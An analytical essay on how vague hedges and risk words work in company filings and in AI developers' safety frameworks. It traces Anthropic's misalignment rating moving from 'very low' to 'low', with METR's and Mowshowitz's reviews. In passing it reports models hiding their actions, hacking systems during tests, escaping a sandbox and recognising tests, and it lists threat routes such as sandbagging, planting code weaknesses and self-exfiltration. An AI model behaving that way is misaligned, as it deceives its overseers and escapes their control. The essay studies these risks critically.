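Many hedges are boilerplate, standard text that companies repeat every year whatever their circumstances, and they neither inform nor conceal. Harvard Magazine (2019) explains why American companies write so much of it. They must warn shareholders about significant risks, and investors can sue over foreseeable problems that a company left out, so companies have good reason to list even tiny ones. According to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, annual reports in 2014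 were more than six times as long as in 1995.

Boilerplate hedges do harm even if nobody means to deceive, because they make it harder to tell which hedges are informative. Suppose half of a report's judgments are weakly supported, and an honest author hedges 80% of those but only 10% of the well-supported ones. A reader who sees a hedge can be 89% sure that the judgment is weak (0.8 ÷ 0.9). If a lawyer then hedges half of the remaining judgments, this falls to 62% (0.9 ÷ 1.45). If the lawyer hedges everything, it falls to 50%, the same as if the reader had ignored the hedges.

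Changes to boilerplate can be very informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' quarterly and annual reports with their earlier ones. Investors who bought shares in companies that had kept their wording, and bet against companies that had changed it, would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk, or more than 22% a year. Changes in wording also predicted companies' future earnings and bankruptcies. In their 2018 working paper, Cohen and colleagues found that the most revealing changes concerned top executives, lawsuits and the risk section.

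Prices moved only when the news emerged later, not when the reports came out, so investors had apparently overlooked the changes to the text. Changes probably matter because copying last year's text takes no effort, whereas someone has to decide to edit it, often because a lawyer thinks the old version is no longer safe to publish.

*Lazy Prices* is the best evidence that wording can carry information despite an author's interests, but it may not fully apply to AI developers' reports. Cohen and colleagues studied two decades of reports in a format that regulators had largely fixed, while AI developers still redesign their documents often and describe a new model each time. The paper also measured how much the text changed rather than how vague it was.

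It may also help to look at a company's unscripted communications. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) notes that regulation and accounting standards shape managers' language less on earnings calls than in filings, so their language on calls varies more from one period to the next. AI developers' interviews and answers to reviewers' questions might similarly contain fewer routine hedges than their risk reports, though staff also speak less carefully in those settings.

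### In defence of vagueness

Some vagueness is honest, because an author who has only a rough idea of a probability would mislead readers by giving a precise one. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) describe a common worry that numbers in intelligence analysis create "illusions of rigor" and make decision makers think an estimate is more scientific than it is. Deversi and colleagues concede a similar problem with their own proposal, since forcing an organisation to be precise when it is vague because of uncertainty will leave readers with overprecise beliefs.

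A less obvious defence is that vagueness can help both sides even when their interests conflict. In *Intentional Vagueness*, Blume and Board (2008) show that a vague language, in which readers don't always interpret the same message the same way, can reduce that conflict and leave both sides better off.

In an invented example, a developer wants the regulator's estimate of its risk to be 0.3 below the truth. If the language is precise, this gap is too wide for any message to be credible, and the regulator learns nothing. Suppose instead that the language is so loose that the regulator takes "low" to mean "high" three times in eight. Since many of the reports it reads as "high" are really "low", it estimates only 0.6 when it reads "high", and 0.4 when it reads "low". This makes "high" less alarming, so developers are more willing to say it. A developer with a risk of 0.8 wants an estimate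 of 0.5, halfway between the two, so any developer with a higher risk prefers to say "high". The regulator's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.073, and the developer's loss falls by the same amount.

The gain is small, and it exists only because the developer was too biased for plain language to work. Blume and Board also find that senders often choose to be vaguer than the language forces them to be. In equilibria that meet a stability condition, they do this more as the conflict of interest grows. So even where vagueness helps both sides, a lot of it can be a sign that their interests differ greatly.

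### Telling the uses apart

A hedge is more likely to be informative if the developer gives a reason for it. If a developer writes, "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices, because only eight people took part in our trial," readers know what the doubt is about and what would reduce it. They can ask for a larger trial, and a reviewer can check whether the small sample was the main problem. Without the reason, the hedge might be only routine legal caution. A developer could still mention a minor reason and leave out a serious one, so a stated reason helps most when someone outside the company can see the underlying results.

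The best sign of boilerplate is wording that doesn't vary between cases. But an author who hedges only in some cases may be concealing something, as the leaders in Serra Garcia's study were when they became vague only about intermediate values. Deversi and colleagues mention that researchers often report a strong result exactly but describe a borderline one only as significant at the 5% level. Likewise, if a system card gives percentages for nine tests and calls the tenth result "comparable to earlier models", a reader has reason to suspect that the tenth figure was unwelcome.

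A hedge is also more credible when it goes against its author's interests. A company that writes "our tests may have missed dangerous abilities" may have to run more tests or delay a release, so it has little reason to say this unless it believes it. "Our tests may overstate the danger" contains the same hedge but has no downside for the company and makes its product look safer. Investors' stronger reaction to analysts' negative comments fits this reasoning. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds an extreme case in a model of senders who dislike lying. When lying has no downside for the sender, the sender in the equilibrium it studies always sends the same message, which conveys no information. For AI companies, however, an apparent downside is an imperfect guide to sincerity, because a warning about danger can also advertise how capable a model is or make its developer seem responsible.

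Finally, a reader can ask whether any outcome could contradict the statement. "Misuse remains possible" is consistent with every outcome. A developer could instead write, "We expect fewer than ten confirmed cases of serious misuse in the next six months, though our monitoring is incomplete," which expresses uncertainty but could still turn out to be wrong. Honest authors can't always make such predictions, especially about unprecedented catastrophes, but they can often make a smaller claim that someone could test, such as how much they expect a model's score to rise if outside experts try harder to draw out its abilities.

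Companies that know readers look for these signs could imitate some of them. Adding reasons and varying the hedges takes only careful drafting. Damaging admissions and claims that events could contradict are harder to fake, because the company has to accept the damage or risk being wrong in public. Those two signs therefore deserve more weight, though they will probably be the rarest.

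## Vague thresholds and promises in safety frameworks

A developer can be vague about how dangerous its model is, or about what it will do in response. "The risk is low" is an estimate, and it may be vague because the evidence is thin. "We may pause training if the risk becomes unacceptable" is a promise, which the company could make exact without more evidence by deciding what it would do. A vague promise therefore mainly shows that the company wants to keep its options open. Readers can learn little about residual risk from the word "may", because a company that is sure its models are safe and one that expects serious trouble could both write it.

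Safety frameworks mix estimates with promises, and some sentences could be either. A typical commitment has the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y", and a vague X loosens the promise even when Y is firm. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve" its current protections against the misuse of its models for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these protections among the things Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do. But Anthropic only "expects" to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry. This wording could be a forecast about how attackers will adapt, or a way to avoid promising.

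### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI graded how much companies had committed to. They derived 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the practice, to 100%, and it earned less for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

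Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the vagueness. The researchers concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". This still earned one of the four best scores for a policy on halting development.

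None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and xAI set a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Neither said what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. A severity figure alone sets no limit on risk, because a 1% annual chance of 1,000 deaths means ten expected deaths a year, while a 0.001% chance means one per century. Eight companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

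These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Companies with similarly rated frameworks can evidently differ in their safety practices. A company can also break a firm promise, as xAI did when it released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share test results. SaferAI's grades are also partly subjective. It helped write G42's framework, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI graded.

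Readers may learn more from a change in a promise than from its wording. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, had no such thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons to distrust the tests, but a reader who compared the two versions would have learned something about the model that wasn't in the final text.

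### The requirements behind a system card

A system card should let readers check whether a model meets its developer's standards, but this is difficult if the card doesn't state them. Khuu and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the 74 claims in the GPT-5 card to the 22 requirements they seemed to serve. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected the claims and drafted the requirements. They settled both lists in meetings with a third expert, who specialised in safety-critical systems. Khuu and colleagues had to take definitions of some terms, including "safeguard" and "violent attack", from outside the card.

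To meet at least six of the requirements, GPT-5 only has to match or beat earlier models, for example in resisting jailbreaks, so a model could meet them at any absolute level of risk. Only one claim in the card supports the requirement that GPT-5 "shall be fair". Another requirement is the promise of more research on emotional dependence, but no test of the model could show whether OpenAI had kept it. Three others, including the one on biological and chemical dangers, depend on OpenAI's safety framework, so an auditor needs that document as well as the card. The researchers reconstructed the requirements themselves, so they may have introduced some of the vagueness.

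### One danger, three thresholds

The three leading developers all set a threshold for AI help with biological weapons. The wording below comes from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Developer | Who receives the help | What the model must do | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
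| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Help them make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "significantly" |
| OpenAI ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats | "meaningful" |
| Google | People or groups with low to medium resources | Add to the expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI | "severe" |

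The key words in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe how much a model helps, while the key word in Google's describes the scale of the harm. A model that greatly helps novices carry out small attacks could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. Google has a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

Each of these words allows a very wide range of readings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's threshold because it could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second. OpenAI also dropped the levels "low" and "medium" in 2025 because it didn't use them in practice. This was a reasonable simplification, but readers can no longer see when a model moves from one to the other,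 as GPT-4o did on persuasion.

### Models near the line

When a model is close to a threshold, its classification depends on the judgment of the company's staff. OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. A group of senior staff then makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and can ask for deeper testing, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. If its staff decide that the model is still far from that level and that the risks are acceptable, they can reset the alert.

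In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, and it now asks for an argument that the model is safe. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling out the threshold with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's sabotage risk rather than rely on those assessments alone.

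Developers sometimes apply the stricter category as a precaution. OpenAI's system card *ChatGPT agent* covers a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the launch as High for biology although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. This suggests that OpenAI thought the chance was large enough to justify the safeguards, but not how large it was. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. Precaution then makes sense whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1% (1 ÷ (1 + 99)), so a developer that treats a model as High could believe the chance is 2% or 60%. Because a model treated as High also gets stronger safeguards, its residual risk may be lower than that of a slightly weaker model left in the ordinary category.

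Readers later learned whether OpenAI's model Astra had reached a risk threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, the level above High. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the threshold. Here "cannot rule out" was an early warning, and it was credible because OpenAI restricted its own work at the same time. But this is one case, and OpenAI might use the same phrase about models that turn out to be well below the threshold.

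The Astra case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether this applied to a model that might have reached that level. On 7 August it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building.

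### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, settles in advance what counts as a breach. A standard, such as "drive at a safe speed", leaves that to whoever judges the case afterwards. "Significantly help" is a standard, whereas "scores above 80% on this biology test" would be a rule.

A company can follow a rule exactly and still miss its purpose. A patient novice might do harm with a model that scored 79% on the biology test, while a model that scored 85% might be useless in a laboratory. Tests also go out of date. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test its models every three months, and the company found that this led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The policy also required a fixed safety margin between tested models and dangerous ones, which Anthropic couldn't reliably measure with its methods. In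 the policy's changelog, Anthropic gives these problems as reasons for the looser requirements it adopted in 2024. The company now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid".

The main objection to terms such as "significantly" is that nobody can prove a company's use of them false. Suppose a trial found that novices with a model completed 30% more of the steps towards making a pathogen than novices without it. The developer could reply that this is not significant, and no fact about the trial would refute it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is easier to check. One way a model can meet it is by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. People could still argue over what counts as a generation, but some results would clearly meet the threshold and others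 clearly wouldn't.

Standards work in law largely because courts apply them, and their decisions gradually make a term like "safe speed" more definite. An AI developer writes its own standard, judges whether it has met it and can revise it afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. Until they do, the objection to vague thresholds seems stronger than the defence. Companies wouldn't have to switch entirely to rules, though. They could announce in advance a test result that would lead them to presume a threshold had been crossed, and publicly explain any decision that it hadn't.

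### Anthropic's two reworded thresholds

People can still disagree about what a threshold means even when its wording is more exact. Anthropic's February 2026 policy set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the overall rate, which is probably harder to double because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

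In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to address cases where progress is steady or slowing, but much faster than it would be without AI. Suppose effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, has been growing ninefold a year. Without AI's help it would now grow only threefold a year, which is half the pace because it would take two years to grow ninefold (3 × 3 = 9). With AI's help it still grows ninefold a year, so AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to capture runaway acceleration. Growth would have to reach about 81-fold a year (9 × 9), and it would have to be plausible that automation was largely responsible. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost.

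The other reworded threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Since May it has applied to models that can substitute for the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed the Mythos 5.2 system card, finds the new wording on AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He is more worried about the weapons threshold, because a model might help people develop a new weapon without replacing an expert.

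All three revisions appear to make a threshold harder to cross. Anthropic had to settle the ambiguities somehow, and its reasons for the research threshold are sensible, but a company that resolves its own vague terms is tempted to resolve them in its favour. Mowshowitz says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He would expect a company to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it hadn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because they will be prone to rationalise when rushing to release a model. He would let a company relax a threshold on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is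 about to cross it.

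## Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" risk

Since October 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly used words to rate the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe by acting in ways the company never intended. It called this risk "very low" until August 2026, when it switched to "low". The two ratings are unusually easy to compare because the author and the danger stayed roughly the same and both ratings use the word "low". Anthropic also published a long argument for the new rating, so readers can compare the word with the reasoning behind it.

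### Five ratings in thirteen months

| Date | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for" previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |
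| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave four reasons for the first rating: Opus 4's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models that the company knew better, and monitoring and security measures that were "incomplete but nontrivial". Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these weakened seriously. It gave no probability because its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

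Even in that first release, only the phrase "very low" stayed constant. The risk was "not completely negligible" in the summary, "not negligible" in the introduction, and "not fully negligible" in the post by Bowman and colleagues announcing the report. All three describe the same assessment, so similar small differences between later documents are weak evidence that the assessment changed.

In February, Anthropic kept that rating in a report on Opus 4.6, a stronger model that it had struggled to place below its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), first dated 7 April, separately assessed a newer model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen it take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. The company didn't think this made seriously harmful actions much more likely,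 but it rated the risk higher than before.

So Anthropic's estimate had already risen by April, although the main phrase was still "very low". Someone who tracked only that phrase would have missed the change. The added comparison showed that the estimate had risen but not by how much, since a risk can grow tenfold and still be very low.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" on 14 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which models had hacked real systems during tests.

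Pogorelec reports that in November Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. Anthropic did not return to "very low", even though Mythos 5.2 broke out of its limits far less often in the weakened-sandbox test than Mythos 5, one of the two main models behind the August rating. This makes sense if Anthropic had raised the rating because it trusted its evidence less. A better test score does little to remove doubts about the tests, especially when the model suspects more often that it is being tested.

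### The same danger, differently defended

The definition of the danger changed slightly over this period. Anthropic called the category "sabotage" in its February Risk Report and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. The pilot report examined nine routes to catastrophe, and the August report examined eight, leaving out the one where a model harms its developer by leaking secrets. In October, Anthropic had felt least able to rule out that route, though it was also the furthest from direct catastrophe. Dropping a route should lower the rating if it has any effect, so a broader definition doesn't explain the rise.

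The claims supporting the rating changed more than the rating did. In October, Anthropic stated without qualification that on complex tasks Opus 4 "is not capable of reliably hiding its reasoning or otherwise covering its tracks". In August, it claimed only that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning a strong ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. Another October claim, that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, has no counterpart among the eight main claims in August, presumably because it was no longer true of newer models.

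The supporting claims didn't all change in the same direction. Anthropic considered it "unlikely" in October that Opus 4 had stable dangerous goals, and "very unlikely" in August that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. The August claim is narrower, so "very unlikely" doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more confident. Readers can learn more about why the risk had risen by comparing the supporting claims than by comparing only "very low" with "low".

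### The August argument step by step

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards. It divides this total into three parts. The first is harm from misalignment that arises by itself in training, through the eight routes Anthropic lists. These include a model deliberately underperforming on safety research, planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, and copying itself to outside computers. The second is harm through unlisted routes, and the third is harm from misalignment that someone builds into a model on purpose.

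Most of the argument concerns the first part, which Anthropic splits again by kind of misalignment. Some kinds are already known. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, meaning that it affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in particular situations. For each kind:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

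Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, since they are true whatever the values are. Everything the argument says about the size of the risk therefore comes from the words that Anthropic puts in place of the values:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It does occur, but the expected harm is "low" | "likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | Occurrence is "very unlikely"; no separate claim about the harm | "somewhat likely" |
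| Unknown and context-dependent | The expected harm is "low" | "likely" |

The reasoning differs from row to row. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but it thinks they were mostly trying to complete their tasks, which makes catastrophic harm improbable. If a model were pervasively misaligned, signs would probably have appeared in training or testing. That reasoning is weaker for context-dependent misalignment, because a model could behave well in every test and badly in one rare situation. Anthropic says it is less confident here. It expects safeguards to prevent most harm from the known and context-dependent kinds, partly because a model would probably need several attempts and the company would notice at least one.

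Anthropic makes one claim about each of the two remaining parts. It considers its list of routes "sufficient", meaning that harm through unlisted routes is small enough to set aside, and it calls the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low".

Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If they did have them, the absence of warning signs would prove little. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail in that case, so the eight claims are not independent.

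### What the words allow

Anthropic carefully defines its technical terms, including "pervasive" and "misalignment". But Mowshowitz, who went through the report claim by claim, thinks no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and concludes that the final rating is bound to be "kind of vibey".

Borrowing the climate panel's definitions shows how little the words guarantee. Take unknown pervasive misalignment. On the panel's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. The scale has no "somewhat likely", but suppose, generously, that it means the same as "likely", or at least 66%. Safeguards would then fail to prevent the harm at most 34% of the time:

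0.10 × 0.34 = 0.034

The chance that such misalignment exists and that safeguards fail to prevent its harm could be as high as 3.4%, or about one in 29. It could also be close to zero, and Anthropic probably had a much lower figure in mind, but a reader who has only the words and these definitions can't lower the upper bound. Even "exceptionally unlikely", the panel's strongest term, would lower it only to 0.34%. To guarantee a figure below 0.1%, Anthropic would have to put the chance of pervasive misalignment below about 0.3%.

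The second factor may also be worse than it looks. It applies only when pervasive misalignment exists and the company hasn't noticed it. Mowshowitz argues that safeguards have by then already missed a great deal and probably won't prevent the harm. If they prevent it only one time in ten, the bound rises to 9%.

Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the same report. For new kinds of biological weapons, it puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives one in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives one in 500. The overall estimates that Anthropic discusses run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times the single-group figures, which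 would be consistent with about ten such groups.

That range spans a factor of 400, so the danger is still uncertain, but having numbers let Mowshowitz say exactly where he disagreed. He thinks the figure for use is far too low, especially for accidental release, and that large states would be more likely to try if they expected to succeed. Anyone can recalculate the result with his assumptions. On misalignment, where Anthropic gave no figures, he could say only that he was "inclined to say risk is 'medium'", and nobody can work out how far that is from "low".

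### An argument for "very low" and a rating of "low"

At the end of its assessment, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of" very low risk, but it chose "low" because its overall uncertainty had increased. These statements can be consistent if "very low" is the estimated risk assuming Anthropic's reasoning is sound, while the "low" rating also accounts for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend allowing for this chance.

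Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic draws the line between "very low" and "low" at 0.1%. Its argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, and the chance would be 2% if the argument were flawed. Before the incidents the company sees a 2% chance of a flaw, and afterwards it sees a 10% chance:

- before: 0.98 × 0.02% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 0.06%
- after: 0.90 × 0.02% + 0.10 × 2% ≈ 0.22%

The figure from the argument itself is the same both times, but the total crosses the threshold. Greater uncertainty tends to raise an estimate as small as 0.06%, which has a lot of room to rise and almost none to fall, but someone who becomes less sure of a 50% chance might revise it in either direction.

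The result depends on how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument failed. If that chance were only 0.2%, the total would go from about 0.02% to about 0.04%, and the rating should have stayed at "very low". So if Anthropic's change was coherent in this sense, the company must believe that the risk would be fairly serious if its argument failed, though it didn't say so directly.

Anthropic may have meant something weaker, since in Mowshowitz's summary it chose the higher rating out of "an abundance of caution". A cautious rating might describe the upper end of what the company considers plausible, so its best estimate could still be "very low". Readers who take "low" as a best estimate should raise their own estimate of the risk, while those who take it as an upper end should mainly become less certain. Anthropic could have made clear which it meant by giving a single probability, or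 a range with a stated meaning.

The argument also may not support "very low" at all. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, this rating alone makes the overall risk at least "low". For example, if engineered misalignment contributes 0.3% and everything else 0.05%, the total is 0.35%. Anthropic might have meant "low enough to set aside", but without definitions, readers can't tell whether it used the word loosely or made a mistake in the argument.

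Anthropic lists four main ways its argument could be wrong: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Many risk documents contain a list like this, and readers usually can't tell whether the developer takes it seriously. The move to "low" shows that Anthropic took its doubts seriously enough to change its rating.

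But readers could not have learned this from the changed word alone. Without the stated reason, most would probably have assumed that the newer models had done worse in tests.

### A correction with a checkable reason

Another change Anthropic made in the same report is easier to judge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company found that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic then revised its February assessment of biological risk, from "very low" to "low" according to Mowshowitz.

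Here the earlier rating was based on a false belief about the filters, and readers know what the mistake was, how long it lasted and how many conversations it affected. They can judge whether the mistake justified a one-step change. For misalignment, they know that some incidents reduced Anthropic's confidence, but not which claims the incidents weakened or by how much.

If the incidents revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning that already existed in February, then the February misalignment rating of "very low" was also too confident. If the new doubts concern only more capable models, the rating may have been right at the time. The move from "very low" to "low" could therefore reflect a growing danger, a late correction or some of each, and anyone extrapolating the trend would need to know which.

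### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the pilot, but its access has varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic published its own report together with METR's review, which was an endorsement with some doubts.

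METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February report on Opus 4.6 and is again based on an unredacted version. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR also reviewed. METR expected the public report to change to match the revision's content, but not necessarily its exact wording. Anyone comparing the wording of successive reports therefore has to check which version of each they are reading.

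METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had also called the risk of catastrophe "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support this rating. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. The rating could still be correct, but METR had given readers a reason to raise one term in the formula for flawed arguments, the chance that the argument is flawed. Anthropic later gave this kind of doubt as its reason for changing the misalignment rating.

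METR (2026) published that criticism in May. By August, Anthropic was calling the risk from automated research "low" and said it was less confident than before. METR agreed with the "low" rating in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic believed its models had not reached its early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, while METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

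So Anthropic and METR agreed on the vague question and differed on the more exact one. Agreement on a word doesn't show that people have the same probability in mind, as Sherman Kent found when his colleagues agreed on "serious possibility". The disagreement about the threshold is more informative, because it shows that informed people looking at much of the same evidence put the speed-up on different sides of a stated line.

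The public can see little of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on those redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

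METR's uncertainty is some evidence that Anthropic's vagueness about automated research is honest, because METR had far more access than the public and has no obvious interest in making Anthropic's models look safe. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, which weakens this evidence.

The misalignment rating received a lighter check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, and they expected different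 terms in future.

Reviewers who see only the developer's own report can check its reasoning but cannot find unfavourable evidence that the developer left out. A veto can matter even when it isn't used, because a reviewer may soften a draft to avoid one. If a company does block a review, readers never learn of it. The review's timing also reduced its value. Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, more than three months after the date the August report applied to, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the following month. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so.

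### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz agrees that the rating should be at least "low" and thinks "very low" would be "a misleading claim at best". He says that even if he accepted all of Anthropic's claims, doubt about the model of risk as a whole would be enough to justify "low". His more important objections are to the argument itself.

He doubts that listing eight routes to catastrophe and answering each one shows that the total risk is low. A student who has seen the exam questions in advance may score well without knowing the subject, and a company that has prepared for eight dangers has likewise shown little about how it would handle a ninth. The list would be better evidence if Anthropic had built its defences without those routes in mind and then found that they worked. He thinks the incidents at OpenAI strengthen this objection, because much of what went wrong there was incidental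 damage, while Anthropic's scenarios focus on models that cause harm on purpose.

He also thinks Anthropic makes too much of the difference between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it would pass every test, yet it could behave badly throughout ordinary use. Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that test awareness matters most when a model is dangerous, because a dangerous model has the strongest reason to behave well in tests.

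Reading the report made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he assumed that Anthropic had presented its best arguments, and they were weaker than he had expected. His reasoning is sound if that assumption is correct. His reaction also shows that a long written argument for a reassuring conclusion can make a reader less confident in it, which a bare rating of "low" could hardly have done.

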